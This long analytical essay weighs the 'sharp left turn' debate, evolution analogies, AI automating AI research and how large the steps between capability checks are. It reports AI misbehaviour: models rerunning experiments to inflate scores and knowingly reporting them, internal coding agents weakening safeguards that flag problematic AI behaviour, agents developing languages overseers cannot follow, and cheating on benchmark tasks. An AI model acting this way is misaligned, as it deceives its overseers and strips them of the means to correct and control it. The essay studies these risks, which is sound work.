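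In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that hardly any historical comparison would meet this standard, since the causes always differ in some way. Mowshowitz also proposed a thought experiment in which civilization reached its present state through millions of years of slow, steady gains, and people turned out to be strongly and consciously devoted to spreading their genes. That history would surely make a sharp left turn seem less likely, so the actual history must make it seem at least a little more likely.

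Pope replies in a long comment that compares how likely the human leap was if learning systems have general features that tend to produce sharp left turns with how likely it was if they don't. As Pope reads him, Soares thinks the leap was almost certain with such features and almost impossible without them, which would make it strong evidence that they exist. Pope thinks the leap was almost certain either way, because culture was enough to cause it, so it provides almost no evidence for either theory. Pope considers Mowshowitz's imaginary history close to impossible, and says it would contradict nearly all his models of how learning systems gain abilities.

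The reasoning is sound, but it depends on how sure one is about culture. Suppose someone starts out giving a 30% chance that the general features exist. Let the probability of the human leap be 0.9 if they do. If they don't, let it be 0.9 if Pope is right about culture and 0.1 if he is wrong. The person's belief after taking the human leap into account then depends on their confidence in Pope:

| Confidence in Pope's account | Probability of the leap without general features | Belief in general features afterwards |
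|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 79% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 44% |
| 80% | 0.74 | 34% |
| 100% | 0.90 | 30% |

The inputs are made up, but they show how Pope and Mowshowitz could both have a point. Only someone who is certain that culture explains the human case can dismiss it entirely as evidence. Kulveit's question and the second leap are good reasons not to be certain, and Mowshowitz adds that the explanation wasn't obvious to most people until they had seen the result. Someone who finds Pope mostly convincing should still treat the human leap as weak evidence, though Soares needs it to be much stronger.

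### One training run or two

Pope thinks modern people behave differently from their ancestors because their brains had different training. A brain learns throughout its life from pleasure, pain and failed predictions. A forager's brain learned from the savanna, and an accountant's learned from school, television and an office. People who use evolution as a warning about AI goals usually describe humans instead as a system that natural selection trained in one environment and that stopped behaving as before when the environment changed. Pope thinks this misdescribes the training. Genetic fitness is also not among the signals a brain learns from, so he finds it unsurprising that people don't pursue it.

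Whether Pope is right depends on what counts as the trained system. Natural selection shapes genes, which build the sources of pleasure and pain that train the brain. Those genes have changed far less than people's surroundings. A taste for sweetness once led people to ripe fruit and now leads them to fizzy drinks. As Pope says, someone who drinks them has a new brain with new experiences, but the taste comes from old genes that now operate in a setting where it does harm. So at the level of the genes, one trained system did move to a new setting.

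People who change their behaviour in mid-life are also a difficulty for Pope's argument. A woman who grew up without reliable contraception and starts using it at 30 has much the same brain as she had at 29. Pope could rightly reply that she is still learning, but desires she formed under the old conditions now lead to fewer children under the new ones. Different upbringings probably explain some, but not all, of the difference between ancestral and modern families.

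Mowshowitz thought Pope's account wouldn't be comforting even if it were correct. If goals depend on the details of what each learner learns from, a new learner with new experiences could end up with quite different goals. This baffled Pope, who asked where else goals could come from. Pope's account does at least suggest that whoever controls the learning can influence the result. Natural selection involves no such control, because nothing in it corrects an individual while it is learning a habit that will lower its fitness. Christiano's comparison with animal breeding was also meant to include the control that natural selection lacks.

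### Family size before contraception

Kaj Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, questions whether contraception broke anything. Drawing mainly on the book *The Anthropology of Childhood*, Sotala reports that culture and economics have always affected how many children people raise. Foragers have to carry their children and get little work out of them, whereas farmers can put theirs to work early, so farmers have larger families. Foragers also kept their families small without modern technology. The Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children, and the Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three children per family. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births in one study ended in infanticide.

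Sotala concludes that the sex drive was never enough by itself. People evolved to want sex, children and many other things, and to weigh them according to their circumstances, as they still do. In one 2022 study, 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any, so the desire for children remains common. Sotala also mentions Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning modern people to forager habits.

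One weakness of the comparison with foragers is that a small family can serve a forager's fitness for a reason that doesn't apply to well-off couples today. A forager mother who can carry only one infant may raise more surviving children if she doesn't try to keep two, whereas a well-off couple who stop at one child could feed five. The anthropology shows that small families are old, but it doesn't show that modern ones also serve fitness. It also doesn't separate culture from income or schooling as a cause of the recent fall in birth rates.

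### Have humans left fitness behind?

Jacob Cannell argues more boldly in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that humans are an enormous success by the standard of natural selection, since they outnumber a typical great ape species by more than 10,000 to one. If intelligent species tended to lose interest in reproducing, Cannell would expect archaeologists to find traces of some that had died out, such as ruined cities built by elephant-like animals. That part of the argument is weak, because there would also be no ruins if no other species had ever become intelligent enough to build a city.

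Commenters replied that Cannell was using the wrong measure of success. Natural selection favours a larger share of the next generation, not a larger total. If a gene gives its carriers slightly more children than their neighbours but makes everyone in the species have slightly fewer than before, it will spread even as the population shrinks. Another commenter objected that a gene would then count as perfectly successful if it cut a species from a million members to ten, provided that all ten carried it. That would be an absurd goal for anyone to have, but selection can produce that outcome.

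Katja Grace, in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, proposes an even broader standard. Natural selection in its widest sense favours whatever continues to exist, and humanity has a decent chance of lasting a very long time and perhaps of spreading to other galaxies. One commenter objected that surviving and spreading are useful for almost any goal. The same objection works against Cannell, because a population of eight billion shows that humans are very capable, but they could have reached it while caring about all sorts of things.

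Sotala doubts that fitness was ever the target of natural selection, and gives the example of a breeder who wants pale moths. The breeder starts with 100 moths of various shades, which carry 120 copies of a gene for paleness and 80 of a gene for darkness. The breeder mates only the palest, so each copy of the pale gene leaves 45 copies on average in the next generation, and each copy of the dark gene leaves 32.5. These numbers are the genes' fitness, but the breeder was selecting for paleness, and fitness only measures how strongly. Sotala thinks natural selection works the same way, favouring different traits at different times, as when English moths darkened in sooty cities and grew pale again once the air was clean. If so, the question is whether people have kept the particular desires that selection favoured, and mostly they have. A commenter objected that wild moths have no breeder.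 Their colour changed both times because the new colour helped them survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction seem a more constant target than any colour.

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (October 2022), Soares accepts that people care about their children but argues that they don't try to maximize their genetic fitness, a narrower claim than his critics sometimes suppose. He asks whether people would agree to die if a being made from their atoms would then devote itself to spreading their genes. Almost nobody would, though someone who cared only about genetic fitness would accept immediately. He also thinks parents would still love children who had somehow given up their genomes. As a commenter notes, evolutionary psychologists have held since the late 1980s that animals evolve specific drives towards food, mates and offspring rather than a general drive to maximize fitness.

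Soares is right about individual motives, and his critics mostly argue about something else. In the comments, Sotala accepts the weak lesson that a drive can outlive the purpose it evolved for, so its effects may change when circumstances do. Sotala distinguishes this from the strong lesson that behaviour will by default change so much that nobody could recognize the original purpose in it. The human record doesn't establish the strong lesson, since most people still want children and look after the ones they have.

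### Selection as a correction loop

Natural selection corrects for traits that reduce reproduction. A commenter on Cannell's essay argued that groups with low birth rates will dwindle, and that people who want large families will replace them. Another replied that culture may change too quickly for this selection to matter.

A rough calculation supports the second commenter. Suppose that 1% of people inherit a wish for a large family, always pass it on to their children, and raise three children for every two that other people raise. Their numbers relative to everyone else would grow by half each generation, but they would still need more than 11 generations, or nearly 300 years, to become half the population. In reality it would take longer, because children often want different things from their parents. Fewer than three generations have passed since the contraceptive pill went on sale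 in 1960.

Natural selection changes genes in very small steps, so it easily meets the first premise of the correction argument. But it fails the fourth, which requires a repair before the next step, because each repair takes centuries and people can transform their circumstances in a few decades.

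## Whether machine learning lacks a comparable reserve

Pope attributes the human leap to an enormous reserve of learning that had always gone to waste. For this explanation to be reassuring about AI, he must also show that machine learning has no such reserve. If developers already keep most of what training produces, no new method can suddenly release a large amount of unused learning. That would make the first premise of the correction argument, that each step in ability is small, more plausible.

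### Three conditions for repeating the human case

Pope describes evolution as learning on two levels. Natural selection adjusts genes at the outer level, and at the inner level each brain makes about a billion adjustments for every step of selection. He thinks any process with this structure would go through a sharp left turn once the inner learners could build on one another's work.

An AI developer who wanted to repeat this would have to do three things:

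1. Deliberately create a learner inside the training process, with an objective of its own that makes no mention of what the developer wants.
2. Give that inner learner about a billion times as much optimization (adjustment towards better performance) as the outer process.
3. Let it run without supervision, limits or intervention.

Pope calls this an insane plan even for a developer who cares only about capability, because it would use nearly all the computing power on learners that the developer then deletes. Developers who suspect they have done this by accident can check whether part of their system updates itself about a billion times as often as the process training it.

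Researchers have tried two-level training. In neural architecture search, an outer program proposes designs for a network and an inner process trains each one to see how well it performs. Pope's most detailed example is Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method for producing networks that pick up new tasks quickly. Its inner loop used 10 to 40 times more computing power than its outer one, a tiny ratio compared with a billion. Other researchers later got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop's work.

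Pope also compares how much computing power goes into tuning and into the final training run. OpenAI's engineers could do little trial and error on the full-sized GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023. They tuned their methods on much smaller models and predicted some of GPT-4's performance from runs with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Pope doubts that all of this tuning used as much computing power as the final run. He is guessing at the total, but even if his guess were a thousand times too low, the ratio of tuning to the final run would still be far below a billion.

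Developers do train each new leading model from scratch, which is somewhat like a generation dying. Pope answers that each model uses so much more computing power than the last that all the earlier ones combined used little by comparison. If each model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, the earlier models together used about 11% as much as the newest. The figure rises to 33% if each uses four times as much, and to 100% if each uses twice as much. In these examples, perfectly reusing every earlier training run would at most double the newest model's computing budget, which is far less than the gain Pope attributes to culture.

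This arithmetic leaves out what models learn while they work. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, may spend an afternoon discovering why a program keeps crashing. Unless it has a lasting memory, it loses that knowledge when the task ends, much as an animal does at death, so developers do discard some learning. Measured in computing power, the loss is still far too small for Pope's comparison, which would require a laboratory to use about a billion times as much computing power to run its models as to train them. But computing power may be a poor measure of what is worth keeping. If a thousand agents solve the same problem separately, there is only one solution to save, but a good solution can spare later agents years of work.

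### The two routes to fast progress that Pope accepts

Pope thinks a fast takeoff could happen in two ways. In the first, AI systems contribute to AI research, and progress accelerates sharply at around the time their contributions exceed those of people. In the second, AI systems seek out training data that will make them more capable. For example, an AI trying to get better at bioengineering might run and analyse experiments in a rapid cycle and surpass human biologists.

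Both routes resemble culture, because what one generation produces helps to train the next, but neither would release a large reserve all at once. Pope also expects that developers can experiment with both in advance. When he wrote in 2023, researchers could already study systems that learned by exploring, as well as many improvements in AI methods. They could measure how each affected alignment without waiting for a takeoff.

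Pope considers the data route riskier because a model gets its values and goals much more from its training data than from its architecture. A model that chooses its own data could therefore drift away from human values through strange feedback loops. The immediate effect of such training is fairly predictable, because rewarding an action in one situation makes similar actions more likely in similar situations. Pope is less confident about what happens after several generations of models have trained on one another's outputs. He expects limits on how far a model can improve its data without running new experiments, just as human theorists get stuck without new observations.

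Developers can experiment on early versions of both loops, which is an advantage over natural selection, but how much they can learn is less certain. A drift too small to detect over three rounds of self-training could be serious after fifty, and a research process with people at every stage may behave quite differently once they leave. The correction argument works only if the early experiments resemble the later loops closely enough to reveal the loops' faults.

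### Generation, selection and accumulation

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training, but thinks Pope has explained only one of the three things that make culture powerful. People generate ideas and pass them on, select the ones that are true or useful, and keep building on what survives. Pope addresses the first, arguing that humans pass on far more than other animals do, and that language models already take in an enormous amount of human writing, so the big change in transmission has already happened.

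Byrnes asks readers to imagine locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has given them new data, because they can tell which of their ideas make sense, discard the others and build on what is left. An AI that could generate, select and build on ideas in this way in any field could go arbitrarily far beyond existing human knowledge. One that only generated ideas would still be useful, but a person would have to select and build on them.

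Selection is the hard part. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, had a built-in simulator that could always recognize checkmate. An AI that writes formal proofs can submit them to Lean, a program that checks every line. Nothing similar exists for military strategy, moral philosophy or running a business. People manage in these fields partly through what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is coherent, which improves with practice even when nobody supplies the right answers.

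Byrnes imagines a cynic replying that people haven't made much progress in those fields either, and he grants that there is some truth in this. If the cynic were entirely right, an AI could improve only as fast as it could run experiments, and Pope's suggestion that new data would be the bottleneck would be plausible. Byrnes calls that view nonsense. Some scientists have always made far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, and in neuroscience, his own field, useful data often sit unnoticed in published papers. An AI with good discernment could therefore advance a long way without running many new experiments that its developers could count.

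Byrnes wrote in 2025 that publicly available models did not have all three abilities to any significant degree. A person who realizes a belief is wrong can drop it permanently, and a scientific community can remove it from textbooks. A model could do something similar only within its context window, the limited text it can work with at one time, or when its developers retrained it. He also noted that, as far as he knew, AI had not yet proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture without help.

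That example soon went out of date. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI released an internal model's results on long-standing open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science on October 6, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that relied on it. This fits Byrnes's emphasis on selection, since AI advanced quickly in a field where a program can check the answers. A formal checker rejects a bad step immediately, while someone has to find the error in an ordinary manuscript.

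### The designer who went away

Byrnes replaces natural selection with an imaginary demigod called Ev, who designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She can't make them want that directly, so she gives them a powerful ability to learn and a set of drives that should have the right effect: pain so that they avoid injury, a liking for sweet food, and curiosity so that they explore. She tests them in Africa at that time, adjusts a few details, finds that they behave as she hoped, and then leaves them alone until 2025.

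Byrnes accepts that most of the drives still work. People like sweet things and try not to get hurt. But they also take drugs to suppress the appetite Ev gave them, and explore imaginary landscapes on a screen to satisfy the curiosity she carefully designed. He thinks this would astonish her. In the analogy, Ev is an AI developer, her choice of drives is the developer's choice of training objectives, and the 100,000 years represent a period in which AI systems work things out without detailed human approval.

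Distribution shifts in animals usually have an outside cause, such as a colder climate, but humans created most of their own by inventing things like ice cream, contraception and video games. Each invention gave them choices that Ev had never tested. An AI that keeps learning would do the same, because each discovery would give it new options, and its developers would have checked its goals only against the old ones. Byrnes also thinks Ev would be even more shocked if she skipped another 100,000 years, even though humans already have culture and would not be releasing any reserve of lost learning. He therefore attributes the sharp break to continuing discovery and treats the one-time release that Pope describes as only the start of it.

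The story meets far fewer of Pope's conditions than evolution does. Ev deliberately designs the learning process and sets it up once, so there is no outer process for it to outpace a billionfold. She chose the drives to serve her aim, although none of them refers to it. The story fully meets only the condition that supervision is lacking. If the story is a fair picture of advanced AI, the third condition matters much more than the second, and Pope's figures on computing power are not relevant to the third.

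Byrnes himself raises the objection that developers can test a system in a sealed environment, examine its internal workings and watch it while it runs. He says that watching it "really changes the mental image", but he has less faith in testing before release. He has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can inspect his own mind, yet he still has no idea what humanity will want in the distant future. People now supervise AI models closely because the models require it, but Byrnes does not expect this to last. An AI cannot run a company, for example, unless it can keep working out new things in areas that its supervisors did not foresee.

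Two readers objected that Ev had an unusually hard job. One pointed out that her instructions were a few crude drives, whereas language models learn from millions of anecdotes about how people feel, along with court judgments and thousands of philosophy books. The other noted that people still avoid injury even though they now face new dangers such as car crashes, and suggested that an AI's reluctance to kill people could last just as well if its training reinforced it strongly enough. That comparison may be too favorable to AI, because a broken leg hurts whatever broke it, while a model's training may not give it an equally dependable signal for every new way of harming someone.

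### Learning that outlasts the learner

Researchers have for some time been trying to make artificial agents accumulate learning. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, gave small neural networks three tasks: working out a hidden sequence of digits, visiting goals in the right order on a 7-by-7 grid while seeing only nine squares, and finding a short route between cities whose positions they could not fully see.

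In one version of the experiment, the networks' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stayed fixed, and the generations differed only in their short-term memory. A new agent could watch the best agent of the previous generation, but less in each successive trial and not at all in the last. To discourage blind copying, the researchers had first trained the networks alongside an expert that sometimes made mistakes. In a second version, each generation started with random weights and trained alongside the previous generation. In both versions, a series of generations did better than a single agent that had the same total experience in one lifetime.

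The total experience was the same, so the advantage came from how the agents divided it up and passed it on. This is a small counterexample to the idea that one long training run is always the best use of a budget. However, the tasks were simple and came with a score. In the first version, the researchers' program also used that score to choose which agent the next generation would watch, so the agents did not have to choose for themselves.

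Language models have since shown signs of cumulative culture. *TerraLingua* (2026) reports that populations of language-model agents can develop norms, institutions and artifacts that other agents reuse. They did so only when they had limited abilities, faced environmental pressure and could leave things behind for one another. Otherwise, their societies collapsed or stopped developing. *GlossoGen* (2026), which studied how agents invent languages and pass them on, concludes that current models have the necessary ingredients for cumulative cultural evolution. It also found that agents can develop communication that people cannot monitor, even when nothing rewards them for hiding it.

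Working systems are less advanced. OpenAI improved GPT-5.6's scores on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 by letting it retain its earlier reasoning and compress older material. This helps a model remember its current work but does not by itself pass anything to a successor. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) proposes a store of explicit knowledge that would belong to no single agent and would be readable by more than the model that wrote it. Later models would inherit the records, much as a physics student learns mechanics without rediscovering it, and would check and revise them. The paper was arguing for such a store in November 2026, which suggests that most agents do not yet share knowledge in this way.

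Models also learn from their own output during training. In Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique that human researchers published in 2026, a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. This is a modest form of Pope's data route, and it still happens inside a training run that people start and stop. Together, these examples show that accumulation among AI agents is possible and that the capabilities it requires are starting to appear. None of them shows agents building on their own discoveries for long enough to surpass human knowledge across many fields, which is what worries Byrnes.

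### AI doing AI research

There is more evidence about Pope's other route. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, its research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the priorities and judged the results. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

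The company published newer estimates on November 18. These are the shares of tasks that agents finished without human help, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported them:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. If they had learned which jobs to keep for themselves, success would have risen without any improvement in the agents. A doubling in seven months is probably too large for that alone to explain, but the figures can't separate the two causes.

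Completing an assigned task is different from having the idea for it. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's staff credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that its coding agent Codex helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision. Claude also supplied some of the ratings behind the figure.

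*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested models on the whole research process, from idea to result. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours, cut them off from the internet and asked them to invent a new way of improving a model after its initial training. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a human-designed method that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique made training much slower, and correcting for time reduced the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

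Both models then made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate their scores, but they reported the lucky results anyway. At least part of the failure was therefore closer to an alignment failure than to a lack of discernment in Byrnes's sense. A research loop that selected ideas based on such reports would accumulate false results unless a person checked each one.

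Newer models did better without inventing anything. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of the human method, which it had apparently memorized. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce that method and gave up. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is still far from automating AI research, although they describe progress as exceptionally fast.

So far, the evidence fits Pope's picture of this route fairly well. AI is speeding up AI research gradually, and people can measure it as it happens. The Rundown AI cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, probably mostly because of help from AI. METR could not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. But even the top of METR's range, 2.8 times, is far below the 100,000-fold difference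 that Pope attributes to culture. The comparison makes his case look slightly stronger than it is, because a research loop can keep accelerating, and a factor of two this year is weak evidence about the factor in three years.

Byrnes would add that none of these figures measures what he means by a sharp left turn. The human leap came from learning, whereas AI systems that build better AI systems are like early humans breeding cleverer children, which never happened. So a laboratory could see only slow growth in automated research and still be surprised by a system that kept learning after release.

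The research figures do bear on supervision, since over half of the harder successes needed a person's help. Pope's third condition is therefore clearly not met inside OpenAI today. But the trend is towards less help, and AI systems now do some of the work on the safeguards. EconoTimes, citing an OpenAI incident report of October 20, notes that two of the company's internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

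### When a release no longer marks a step

People usually measure steps in AI progress by model releases, which works only as long as a model stays much the same until it is replaced. If a model's agents keep what they learn, developers need to measure how much the agents change between checks, as Byrnes implies in replying to the commenter who expected 10% steps.

Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and each is 10% more capable than the last by some agreed measure. Suppose agents running on the model share a growing store of notes and methods, which makes them 1% more capable each week. After 26 weeks, they are about 30% more capable than the system the developers tested. If the next model inherits the notes and benefits from them equally, it starts out about 42% more capable than the tested system, although a list of releases would show an increase of only 10%.

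The developers could make the steps between tests small again by testing the running system as well as the new model. With a test every four weeks, the agents would improve by about 4% between tests, apart from the 10% jump at each release. If they improved by 1% a day, they would be about six times as capable after half a year, and would improve by 7% even between weekly tests. Ev waited 100,000 years, but a much shorter absence could do as much harm if the system learned fast enough. The tests also have to keep working, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) warns that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

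Corrections would also become more complicated. At present, developers who find a fault can retrain the model and replace the old version. But if the fault is a bad habit recorded in shared notes, a retrained model that reads those notes may pick it up again. Two copies of the same model could also behave differently because they had worked for different customers, so a test of one would be weaker evidence about the other. But notes are easier to inspect and delete than anything stored in a network's weights, and a developer who keeps old copies can restore an earlier version. That advantage depends on people being able to read the notes, and the agents in *GlossoGen*, without being asked to, developed languages that people could not follow.

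## How small the steps must be, and how small they are

The correction argument works only if the steps are small, but people often support it with evidence that progress is continuous, which is a different property. A continuous curve has no gaps, but the size of a step depends on how steep the curve is and how long developers wait between checks.

Suppose an AI's ability equals 1 divided by the number of years left before some date. This curve is smooth up to the date. Developers who check every six months, starting three years before the date, will see ability rise from 0.33 to 0.4, 0.5, 0.67, 1 and then 2. The first step is 0.07 and the fifth is 1, about 15 times as large. Ability then exceeds any finite level before the next check. Christiano has used a curve of this shape to describe AI progress, so he can believe progress is smooth without believing the last steps will be small.

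The rate of AI progress can also change abruptly without a jump in capability. A reviewer of Christiano's 2022 essay imagines a new way of building AI that starts out worse than the existing one but improves faster. When the new method overtakes the old one, the capability of the best AI doesn't jump, but every later step is larger.

If progress is continuous, checking often enough will keep each step below any chosen size. Developers still have to work out how often that is, and be willing to stop that often.

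### When smaller steps help

Suppose ability must rise by a total of C, and developers divide the rise into N equal steps. Each step carries some risk of a failure from which they cannot recover. Let that risk be a(C/N)^k, where a is the risk in a step of size 1 and k describes how fast the risk grows with the size of the step. As long as the risks are small, adding them up gives a good estimate of the total:

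N × a(C/N)^k = aC^k N^(1−k)

If C is 10 and a is 0.01, these are the total risks, rounded:

| k | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.1% |

At k = 1, a step one-tenth the size has one-tenth the risk, but there are ten times as many of them, so nothing changes. The 20 faults spread over 40 generations in the earlier example were a case of this. At k = 0, every new model carries the same risk however little it improves on the last, perhaps because any training run might contain a disastrous coding mistake. Extra steps then do harm. (The simple sum would give 100% for the hundred steps, so the table uses the exact figure.)

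At k = 2, the total risk falls in proportion to 1/N. This fits a disaster that requires two new faults in the same step, such as a model starting to sabotage its work just as its developers' monitoring stops detecting sabotage. If each fault has a 10% chance of appearing in a step of size 1, the chance that both appear is 1%. In a step one-tenth the size, each has a 1% chance, and the chance that both appear is 0.01%. Smaller steps help because the faults then tend to appear in different steps, so developers can repair the first before the second appears.

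Smaller steps reduce the risk only if developers also repair faults quickly. Suppose developers take a hundred small steps, but each fault lasts for ten steps, including the one in which it appears. Faults then overlap whenever they appear within nine steps of each other, even if they don't appear in the same step. The total risk is about 18%, which is higher than with ten large steps and every fault repaired before the next step. A laboratory that releases models ten times as often but repairs faults no faster therefore gains nothing from the smaller steps.

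Real risks probably include both single-fault and two-fault disasters. If the chance of a single-fault disaster is 0.2% per unit of ability, such disasters add 2% to the total risk however many steps there are. The total is then about 12% for ten steps, 3% for a hundred and 2.1% for a thousand. By that point, developers would do better to work on the faults that are disastrous by themselves than to make the steps smaller.

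Nobody can estimate k from experience, because there has not yet been an AI failure that people could not recover from. The formula also treats every part of the rise as equally dangerous, although the last part is presumably the worst. If k = 2 and one stretch is four times as dangerous as the rest, a fixed number of steps lowers the total risk most when the steps in that stretch are half the size of the others. Developers would therefore want their smallest steps near the first critical try, but a curve like Christiano's would make the steps there the largest.

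### What to count

In the discussion of Byrnes's essay, one reader proposed measuring "optimization slack", which is how far a system can explore or optimize between checks. The reader gave an example from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Some methods revise their estimates after every move, while others wait until the end of the game. The reader argued that waiting gives the system more room to drift, and that the slack multiplies when one optimization process runs inside another.

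The comparison is loose, since both kinds of method correct the program towards the same reward. Byrnes asked what would set the slack in o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, or in AlphaZero, and the reader admitted they were still looking for a mathematical definition. The idea's practical advantage is that developers can decide in advance to pause a training run and test the model each time the run has used another 1% of its computing power, whereas they learn a model's test score only after training it. But equal amounts of optimization need not produce equal changes in the model, and measuring only training leaves out whatever agents learn after release.

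Benchmark scores measure the change itself, but unevenly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano scored 8% and the slightly larger GPT-5 mini scored 19%, according to Epoch AI. On Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, the two were only about three points apart. Epoch also notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as the best models approach full marks. A model that scores 95% has only five points left to gain, so a large advance could look tiny.

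Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this problem affects every measure of AI ability. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody has a scale on which one more point always means the same increase in ability. Benchmarks can usually rank two models, but they can't establish that one advance was large and another small.

If Lewis is right, people should be careful about calling any step small. Part of the formula still holds, because smoothly stretching the scale does not change k when the steps are small. But it does change a, which would then differ from one part of the scale to another. Two steps of three points each could therefore carry very different risks, and no one could tell from the index alone which was worse.

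### Fourteen points a year

Epoch AI's index is still the best available record of how general AI ability has changed from model to model. It uses at least four benchmark scores for each model, drawn from more than three dozen benchmarks. Epoch finds that the highest score has risen almost linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before they answer. Among earlier models, it rose by 6 points a year.

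Between September 2024 and June 2026, the record rose from 136.6 to 162.5 in 12 steps. Eleven of them were between 0.3 and 3.2 points. The other came in December 2024, when o1 beat the previous record by 6 points. The typical step is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, which is often about three points either way.

These steps look small partly because several companies take turns holding the record. A company corrects its own models, so the more relevant step is often the one from its previous best model to its new one. Epoch's scores include some much larger steps of this kind:

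| Developer | Previous best | New model | Time between releases | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | Muse Spark | 12 months | 19.5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 5 months | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 25 days | 6.6 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | o1 | 3 months | 6.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 months | 5.0 |

At the recent pace, the field as a whole gains 5 to 7 points in about four to six months. Meta's step equals well over a year of that progress. Meta was catching up, so it could learn from what had already gone wrong with its rivals' models. But if its own safety methods had last worked on Llama 4, it had little evidence that they would still work on a model that scored 19.5 points higher. Companies also test versions they never release, so their internal steps may be smaller than the steps between releases.

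The change in pace in 2024 included a step up in capability. On the day OpenAI released its first reasoning models, Epoch's trend line for them was 4.7 points above its line for older models, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same break in four measures of progress and found it in three: the capability index, task length and a combined mathematics score. On those three, reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before.

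The fourth measure, based on an unusual programming test called WeirdML, showed no such break. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers had not trained them for conditions like these. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to improve. The acceleration may therefore have been weaker in other areas. This does little to support the correction argument, because programming and hacking are among the skills a misaligned system would need.

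### The length of a task

METR measures an AI model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs an AI agent on each task six times. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

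A model's time horizon averages over tasks on which its performance varies widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A successor with only a modestly longer horizon could always complete a particular task that GPT-5 never completed. If that task were disabling a monitor, developers could learn little about the danger from the average. Shah and colleagues' conditions for continuous progress rule out such jumps, but a smooth trend in the time horizon doesn't show that none will happen.

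The same proportional increase in task length can also add very different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026) analyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks get barely any harder for AI as their length grows from 2 minutes to 30, but steadily harder beyond that. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early leaps in task length were probably smaller gains in ability than they appeared.

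The measurements matter most for long tasks, but they are also weakest there. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. It later warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. Models also cheat, and reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Metavert puts the doubling time of the horizon since 2023 at about 129 days, with a plausible range of 104 to 158.

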